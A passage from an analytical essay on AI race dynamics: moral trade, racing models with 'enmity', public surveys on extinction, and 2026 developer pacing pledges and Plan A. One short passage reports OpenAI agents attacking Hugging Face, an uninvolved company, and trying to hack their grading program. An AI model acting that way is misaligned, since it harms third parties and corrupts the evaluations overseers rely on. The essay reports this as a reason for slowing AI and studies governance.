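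Lower enmity has a similar effect. When the danger is moderate, neither team gains by hurrying if both have an enmity below about 0.44.

### Trading instead of racing

People can also change what they stand to lose by making a deal. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) discusses trades that are possible only because the parties have different moral views. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor.

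Opponents can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give the same amount to a campaign for it. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send all $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like. Each accepts the deal only if, by their own standards, it is better than the default, which is what would happen without it.

Suppose the two researchers race by default. Each leads a laboratory with an even chance of winning, the winner gets all the world's resources, and hurrying makes the risk of extinction 50%. He values resources linearly, so his score is the share he controls. Her score levels off as her share grows. If she controls *x* percent, she scores *x* ÷ (*x* + 1), so 1% gives her 0.5, 10% gives her 0.91 and 100% gives her 0.99.

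They agree that whoever wins, she will get 10% of the resources and he will get 90%. Since neither has to win, they can also wait until the risk is 10%.

| | Her expected score | His expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Race at 50% risk, winner takes everything | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Agreed shares, still at 50% risk | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Agreed shares, launch at 10% risk | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Sharing nearly doubles both scores even if the risk stays the same. She gives up a chance at resources she has little use for, and he gives up a tenth of the prize to secure the rest. If they can rely on the deal, it also reduces their enmity to 0, because each gets the same share whoever wins.

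Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a similar bargain on a larger scale. People with ordinary ideas of a good society get the Milky Way, total utilitarians get every other reachable galaxy, and each group considers the result almost perfect.

Two actors with linear values gain much less. If both researchers had linear values, an even split would be worth as much to them as a 50% chance of getting everything, so they would benefit only from the lower risk. Forethought suggests that such people might find a way to use resources that satisfies both, such as creating a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. But similar values can make this harder. For example, two people who want the universe to worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

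Forethought also points out that a deal may be easier to reach early. People who are satisfied by a comfortable life today may come to want more and more once they are enormously rich. If the present-focused researcher waits until then to bargain, 10% may no longer be enough for her.

Some plans, such as a launch date, are hard to divide. Ord imagines two people who could do more good by working together, but who would each rather work alone than join the other's project. They can toss a coin and both work on the winner's project, or they can choose one project and have the person who favors it make a side payment, for example by giving to a charity the other prefers. The long-future researcher could similarly fund medical research in exchange for a later launch.

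### Why trades fail

Victoria has to know that Paul isn't secretly eating meat. Ord calls this factual trust. He suggests that people check on each other from time to time, so that both have a reason to keep the deal going, or deposit money that they lose if they cheat. These methods probably wouldn't be enough for a launch, because a laboratory can hide a project for a few months, and a winner that gains control of everything no longer needs its partner's trust or its deposit.

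Ord adds in a footnote that, under most forms of consequentialism, people should break a deal if nobody can enforce it and their reputation won't suffer. The present-focused researcher should therefore be nervous about a utilitarian partner, who could do more good by his own standards if he took back her 10% after winning. He would be a better partner if he thought promises bind him whatever the consequences. Forethought hopes that superintelligence will make unbreakable contracts possible, but two laboratories would need to trust each other before superintelligence exists.

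Victoria also has to believe that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust and thinks it is harder to establish, because Paul himself may not know what he would have done. A laboratory could sell its rivals a six-month delay that it needed anyway for technical reasons. Someone could also start a reckless project in the hope that others will pay to stop it. Ord expects people to stop offering such payments if the payments do more harm than good.

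Threats are a different problem, because one party offers only to refrain from doing harm. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, and she threatens to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he hands over his resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. The racing model leaves out enmities above 1, at which people would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but such people could credibly threaten a reckless launch.

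Threats can do enormous damage even if people rarely carry them out. If someone thinks resources spent on causing suffering do a hundred times as much harm as the same resources spent well do good, then by their values, spending 1% of resources on carrying out threats outweighs the good done by spending the other 99% well. Decent people may also lose most of what they have because they refuse to make threats. Forethought says that people have published very little about threats because learning about the topic can make threats more likely, and that it hasn't studied the problem much itself.

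Even a deal that leaves everyone better off can be very lopsided. In the researchers' bargain, with the launch at 10% risk, she would gain from any share above about 0.4%, and he would gain as long as her share was below about 72%. She would hardly notice the difference between 10% and 72%, but if she held out for close to 72%, he would gain almost nothing. If she had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning the race, she would be better off accepting a share of less than a thousandth of 1% than having no deal.

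Someone with no chance of winning may get no offer. Past reforms often happened because mistreated people protested and went on strike, but as Forethought observes, chickens can't do this, and developers might design digital minds never to complain. Future people can't bargain either, so their interests count only if someone who is bargaining cares about them, as in Kosoy's procedure. The researchers' deal also exposes eight billion people to a 10% risk of death without asking them.

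Ord accepts that a moral trade can make the world worse by outsiders' values. He thinks the benefits would very probably outweigh this if people of all moral views traded, since many trades would also please outsiders. His argument is much weaker if the only traders are the heads of a few companies.

### Racing against rivals with worse values

An actor that can't get a deal may decide that it has to win. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises Scott Alexander's version of the argument, which is that if people who worry about safety slow AI down, they will mostly slow the United States and the most careful companies. Reckless developers will then finish first. Their competence will determine whether the world survives, and their values will determine what happens afterwards.

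If a rival will certainly launch unless you launch first, racing is better by your values when

(1 − your risk) > (1 − the rival's risk) × (1 − *e*).

If hurrying gives your launch a 20% risk and your rival would launch later at a 10% risk, racing is better by your values when your enmity is above about 0.11. With an enmity of 0.9995, racing is better even if your own launch has a 99.9% chance of killing everyone. The long-future researcher's concern for future people made him cautious when he was acting alone, but it can make him extremely reckless if he is confident that only his plan will use the future well.

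The formula assumes that the winner's values determine what the AI does. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues instead that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so everyone dies whether good or bad people build it. Someone who accepts this has nothing to gain by winning, however much she dislikes her rivals.

*Against Racing to AGI* criticizes the argument on different grounds. It argues that a race between powerful countries would make nuclear war more likely and safety research less effective. It also questions whether the winner would completely dominate the losers, and presents international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrents, as a realistic alternative.

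Wei Dai criticises an early plan of this kind in his 2025 post *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. According to Dai, around 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, planned to build a world-changing AI with good values. Others who knew MIRI dispute how central the plan was, and one remembers a broader effort to advance safety research and improve the judgment of important decision-makers. Dai argues that the plan was bad even if making AI safe had turned out to be technically easy:

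- The AI would have depended on the group's own untested theory of what morality is.
- A small team couldn't have found every hidden danger in time. If the team was careful it would never have launched, which made the plan pointless, and if it did launch it would have been reckless.
- A few people would have gained enormous power at some point.
- Most of the world wouldn't have trusted them with it if they had known.
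- The plan encouraged others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and drew attention away from people who wanted a pause.

A commenter who was partly playing devil's advocate doubted the last point. He thought that DeepMind's founders probably never expected MIRI to succeed, and that Yudkowsky's public warnings did more to draw people into AI than the plan did. Those warnings also helped create the field of AI safety. He thought any project to build superintelligence, including an international one, would have the other four problems. He had understood MIRI to be arguing that its plan was very bad but every other plan was worse, so listing the plan's faults wasn't enough to refute that argument.

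Dai preferred to delay AI and first use cloning or embryo selection to raise a generation of much more intelligent researchers. The commenter answered that the geniuses alive today have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so more of them might just bring the same disaster sooner.

Another participant in the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* thought that nobody should build AGI, but that if someone was going to, it might be right to build it first, provided you knew how to make it safe. Dai did not endorse this, because people tend to see themselves as good and careful and others as evil and reckless. If two laboratories each put the risk from their own AGI at 10% and the risk from their rival's at 30%, both will think they should race, even if neither is hostile to the other.

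The participant imagined a team that had checked everything three or four times. Dai replied that cryptographers have published proofs that a system was secure and discovered years later that an assumption was wrong, even though their field has strong incentives to find mistakes. He would be more comfortable if thousands of leading researchers examined an AI design for years or decades, but a team that relies on speed and secrecy can't allow that.

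Dai's *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* quotes an earlier exchange in which Carl Shulman defended small teams. Shulman expected a well-chosen team to set very high standards of proof and abandon any design it couldn't show to be safe. One of Dai's commenters thought events had confirmed this, because MIRI did some confidential research, decided it wasn't going to work and changed course. This is some evidence that a team can stop when its ideas are clearly failing, but much weaker evidence that a team would stop if it believed it had succeeded and feared that a rival was a month behind.

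The devil's advocate was right that a plan has to be compared with its alternatives. Suppose, for example, that an actor has an enmity of 0.5. As before, the risk is 20% if it races alone and 10% if it lets its rival win. Suppose also that the risk is 50% if both race, and that a successful pause cuts the risk to 1% and gives each actor an even chance of winning.

| What happens | Value to the actor |
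|---|---|
| It races and its rival doesn't respond | 0.80 |
| Both pause | 0.74 |
| It holds back and its rival wins | 0.45 |
| Both race | 0.38 |

Racing looks best for the actor only if the rival doesn't respond. Racing can also make the rival hurry, as Dai thinks MIRI's plan did, and in that case the actor would do better to hold back and lose the race. On these figures, the actor should join a two-sided race only if its enmity is above about 0.62.

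## Surveys of values and the record of developers' plans

The racing models assume a set of values for each actor and derive its actions from them. Researchers can also ask people what they value, or watch what AI companies do when a rival might overtake them.

### How bad people think extinction would be

Derek Parfit imagined three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He disagreed, because only the second war destroys humanity's future. In *Psychology of existential risk*, Schubert (2018) treats Parfit's guess about other people as a hypothesis that psychologists can test.

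*The psychology of existential risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether people find extinction "uniquely bad", using 2,507 participants from the British public, the American public and British universities. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and everyone. The study counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad.

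In the largest experiment, only 23% did so. Other participants answered altered versions:

| Version of the question | Found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Original | 23% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% |
| Nobody dies, but 80% or 100% of people become infertile | 47% |
| With a reminder that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe but not the larger | 50% |
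| Humanity has a very long and far better future if it survives | 77% |

The reminder more than doubled the share, so many people who answered the original question probably hadn't thought about later generations. Their answers reflect what came to mind more than a settled view of how much future people matter. Bostrom's remark that governments put existing citizens first fits the original result but fits the last result poorly.

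The original answers imply a rough limit on that weight, if people were adding up losses. With eight billion people alive, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and the larger kills another 1.6 billion. Someone who finds the first difference greater must think losing the whole future is less bad than 4.8 billion deaths. At 40 lost years per death, that is 192 billion years of life. Waiting five years to cut the risk from 10% to 8%, in the earlier choice, was better than launching now only for people who valued the future at more than six trillion years. By this arithmetic, the 77% who didn't find extinction uniquely bad should launch now.

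The other 23% value the future at more than 192 billion years, but that might be one trillion or a trillion trillion. The choice of launch date depends on the actual figure, so it doesn't follow that they should wait.

Schubert and colleagues separated values from beliefs about risk fairly well by telling participants what would happen and asking only how bad it was, but participants' beliefs about how good the future would be could still affect their answers. When the last version of the question described a wonderful future, most people found extinction uniquely bad. So a person who gave the usual answer to the original question may care about future people but expect their lives to go poorly.

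### Restraint for the sake of later generations

Anyone can say that future people matter without giving anything up, so some researchers have put money at stake. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand, Peysakhovich and colleagues gave groups of five players a shared pool of 100 units, from which each player could take up to 20. The pool was refilled for the next group if the group took no more than half; otherwise, later groups got nothing.

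Most players held back, but the pool almost always ran out within a few generations because a minority took far more than their share. The pool lasted when the groups voted and everyone had to take the median amount, but not when the vote bound only some players. Voting restrained the greedy players and reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did.

The players' behaviour resembles a race in which the most risk-tolerant laboratory sets the launch date. Most of the players cared about later generations, but an observer who saw only the empty pools might have concluded that people don't.

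The stakes were small, though, and the next generation were living people. The experiment shows that players will give up some money for strangers who come after them, but it is not evidence that they would delay a cure for ageing for the sake of people who may never exist.

### Surveys about the pace of AI

Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One question, asked in late 2023, was which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% chose faster progress and the rest chose the current speed.

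The assumption about all projects is useful because it removes concern about rivals from the answers. A researcher who opposes slowing down only because China would get ahead should still answer "slower". But the answers still depend on both values and beliefs about risk. The median researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%. Someone who wanted faster progress might have thought the risk much lower, or might have accepted a 5% risk for the sake of new medicines.

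The American public seems more cautious. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

However, people who would accept a 1% risk and people who would accept 10% could both choose "proven safe" and then disagree about whether a particular system had met that standard. To measure acceptable risk, researchers would have to give everyone the same forecast of the benefits, the danger and what a delay would achieve, and then ask for the highest risk they would accept. Neither survey did this, so neither can confirm Häggström's guess that ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk.

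### Caution that depends on rivals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that requires extra safeguards as its models reach set levels of capability and risk. In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The careful laboratory in the racing example could have reasoned the same way, since its restraint changed the launch date only if it was ahead. But a company that mainly wanted to keep its customers could have adopted the same policy. Outsiders can infer from the change that Anthropic expects its rivals to carry on without it, but they can infer very little about how much risk it would accept if they didn't.

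By September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking the whole industry to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) takes up a phrase that AI company staff had used as the title of a letter in July. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with their task, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

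Both reasons are about facts, and so is Amodei's explanation of why he hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023. He says the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, so extra time would have been of little use. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In Bostrom's timing model, the best choice can likewise change from "launch now" to "wait" if waiting starts to lower the risk faster, even when values stay the same.

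His values seem to include much of what the present-focused researcher cares about. He writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Someone who knew only this might have expected him to oppose any delay.

The essay divides what Anthropic will do alone from what depends on others:

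- Anthropic commits itself to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, with access like that of employees, to check whether it keeps its safety promises.
- AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. They would need help from governments, including, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an exemption from competition law.
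- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause.

Anthropic's own promise makes it easier for others to trust a future slowdown, but it doesn't slow anything down. The limits on speed are in the parts of the plan that depend on other people.

### How others answered

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and said that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that the subject had been "a primary topic" at his company for weeks. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from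 the public.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay didn't depend on an agreement with anyone. Judged only by its public statements, Meta would seem much less cautious than its rivals, even though its delays alone would suggest it is as cautious as they are.

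Governments were less welcoming. President Trump refused the proposal and remarked that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Later that month, however, the United States and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and American companies signed a voluntary White House accord that supported steps similar to Amodei's first one.

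In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, and said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost". OpenAI also promised to publish a technical measure of its models' progress, even though this is commercially sensitive.

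That promise may matter more than it seems. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. Publishing progress would help companies check whether others are keeping an agreement, but without an agreement it could make the race more dangerous.

### Six weeks, fourteen days and ninety days

Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on the same day as OpenAI's statement. It announces that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model and outlines laws that would apply to every leading developer. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News reports in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) that training will start in January 2027 instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Training will start later still if the company isn't satisfied with its security and safety work by then. Mynavi also reports that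 smaller research projects continue, and that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others.

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art. During that period, it won't use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days for every developer whose new model is a large advance, and to let officials extend it.

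Anthropic is therefore trying a 14-day delay, between a sixth and a quarter of the delay it would like everyone to accept. The gap is a rare public measure of how much a developer's caution depends on other people's plans. It is a rough measure, because Amodei calls the 14 days a first step, and Anthropic might also want to see how a short wait works before trying a longer one.

He still opposes a complete pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons, and they belong to different parts of the argument:

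| Amodei's reason | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Authoritarian states must not build AI first | Other actors' plans, and how bad their success would be |
| AI will bring great benefits | How much weight to give the people who would gain from them soon |
| It is possible to build AI safely | A forecast |

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. This is a good question because such a pause would remove the concern about rivals. If Amodei said yes, his opposition would depend mainly on that concern, and if he said no, it would depend on the benefits he expects and his confidence in safety. Mowshowitz presumes the answer is no and wants Amodei to say so.

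Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it can be done, or why Anthropic would notice if it couldn't. Amodei's essay also doesn't state an acceptable level of risk. He rejects the comparison of AI to a roll of dice with fixed odds, saying that developers' choices can change the odds and that good choices can make the risks "very small". The timing models already allow for changing odds, but they still need a level of risk at which to launch. "Very small" doesn't supply one, since both researchers in the opening example could call their very different numbers small.

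### What a pause doesn't reveal

An outsider who sees a company delay a model can't tell why. Its leaders may care a great deal about the people at risk. They may have learned something alarming, or fear a lawsuit, a new law or bad publicity. The model may not have been ready. Anthropic says it delayed a model because it wanted a higher standard of security and alignment, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay.

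The same report notes that Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public eleven days earlier. In September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had already pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Karpf was willing to assume that Amodei's concern was real, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* goes further and argues that costly rules would protect established companies from new competitors. It also objects that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

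These critics show that Anthropic could gain from a slowdown, but not that it wants one for that reason, since a company might ask for the same law whether it feared disaster or competition. Other critics find the proposals too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Congressman Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

The more likely a less scrupulous company would be to delay a model, the less a delay should change an outsider's mind. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a company would give up large profits for safety, and you then see it delay a model. A company that would give up those profits would delay the model 80% of the time.

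| How often a purely commercial company would also delay | Your probability that the company puts safety first |
|---|---|
| 80% | 50% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 10% | 89% |

A six-week delay that also pleases regulators might belong in one of the upper rows, while a long pause that lets a rival take the lead would belong in the bottom row. OpenAI's claim that its September pause was costly would therefore be good evidence of its priorities if outsiders could check the cost, but they have only the company's word for it. The company also paused after its own agents had broken into other people's systems, at which point many commercial companies would have done the same.

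A developer's failure to pause is equally hard to interpret. In the racing example, the careful laboratory behaved exactly like the bold one, although their values were very different.

It is easier to check whether developers keep a pledge than why they made it. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators access like that of employees. After Amodei's second essay came out, Mowshowitz wrote that the companies were giving evaluators some access, but less than promised, partly to protect trade secrets. His account is evidence about how far the promise can be relied on.

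### A plan that needs a treaty

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A in July 2026, its description of the best course the United States could take until about 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, by one of the plan's contributors, everything depends on an agreement between the United States and China to regulate AI together.

The two governments don't trust each other, so each has to be able to catch the other cheating. They would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The forecasters estimate that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips. They assume that China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can, and calculate that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage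 this way.

Both countries would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts and spend up to ten years using them to work out how to make superintelligence safe. People would already have new cures and enormous economic growth by then. The plan offers something to both the present-focused researcher, who wanted to wait about nine years, and her colleague, who wanted to wait at least two decades.

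But the main limit on the length of the wait in Plan A is how long the agreement can last, not their values. *Introducing Plan A* points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years, and that the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before lapsing in 2026. Chips and training methods also improve, so a dangerous system might one day need only equipment that is easy to hide. Someone whose values favour a sixty-year wait would have to accept a much shorter one if she thought the treaty would fail after fifteen.

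Plan A assumes that America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves as they naturally would and tries to thwart America when that serves their interests. China agrees to a guaranteed tie because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so a tie would be an improvement. That argument is plausible for China, but it makes America's agreement harder to explain, since America gives up its lead. A president who believes that whoever wins AI wins has an enmity close to 1, and would prefer a tie only if he thought the danger was very severe.

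*Introducing Plan A* admits that readers may doubt whether governments would have the will to carry out the later stages. It answers that trustworthy AI forecasters would help voters and politicians see which policies work. But governments would have to sign the treaty before those forecasters exist. Other countries would follow the rules in return for a share of the benefits and have something less than a vote, because the plan assumes they couldn't do much with AI on their own.

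The proposals differ greatly in what they need from other people:

| Proposal | What its backers can do alone | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's two essays | Admit evaluators, delay one model, wait 14 days | Laws for all leading developers, and agreements with authoritarian states |
| OpenAI's statement | Publish a measure of progress | Shared limits on capability |
| Plan A | Prepare the inspection technology and argue for the treaty | Agreement between the United States and China, and inspections for over a decade |

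Plan A requires the most, and it fails most completely if one of the two governments refuses. Anthropic could carry out parts of its proposals alone, but those parts would remove only a little of the danger.

### Seeking a slowdown while preparing for a race

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues that people don't have to choose between trying to stop the AI race and preparing for it to continue. It replies to Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, who had divided people concerned about AI into those who want to race safely and those who don't want to race. Someone who thinks an international slowdown is unlikely can still say publicly that it would be good, but many people who work on making a race safer are reluctant to sign a statement saying so.

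The post suggests that some of them want status and have persuaded themselves that their own company must win. One commenter thought that people who claim they can build AI safely should have to defend the claim against serious critics. Another had talked to several such people and found them sincere, though perhaps also biased by a wish to feel in control. This commenter also listed reasons an honest person might oppose an early pause: the world might become unstable during it, officials might run it badly, or governments might agree to a better one after seeing a frightening demonstration. Outsiders who know only that someone hasn't signed can't tell which of these reasons applies.

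Anthropic is now trying both plans at once, building some of the most capable systems in the world while asking for laws to slow everyone down. Amodei says that being ahead lets the company pull others towards safer practices, but admits it also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into both a race on safety and a race on capabilities, which is a bad trade if even the best company's safety work is far from adequate.

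The two aims conflict most clearly over China. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects to this combination, citing a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one case, the leader would pause but the country behind would use the pause to catch up. A greater fear of losing control of AI would change that country's decision, but a smaller supply of chips would not. The Global Times had already treated the restrictions as the real purpose of the proposal.
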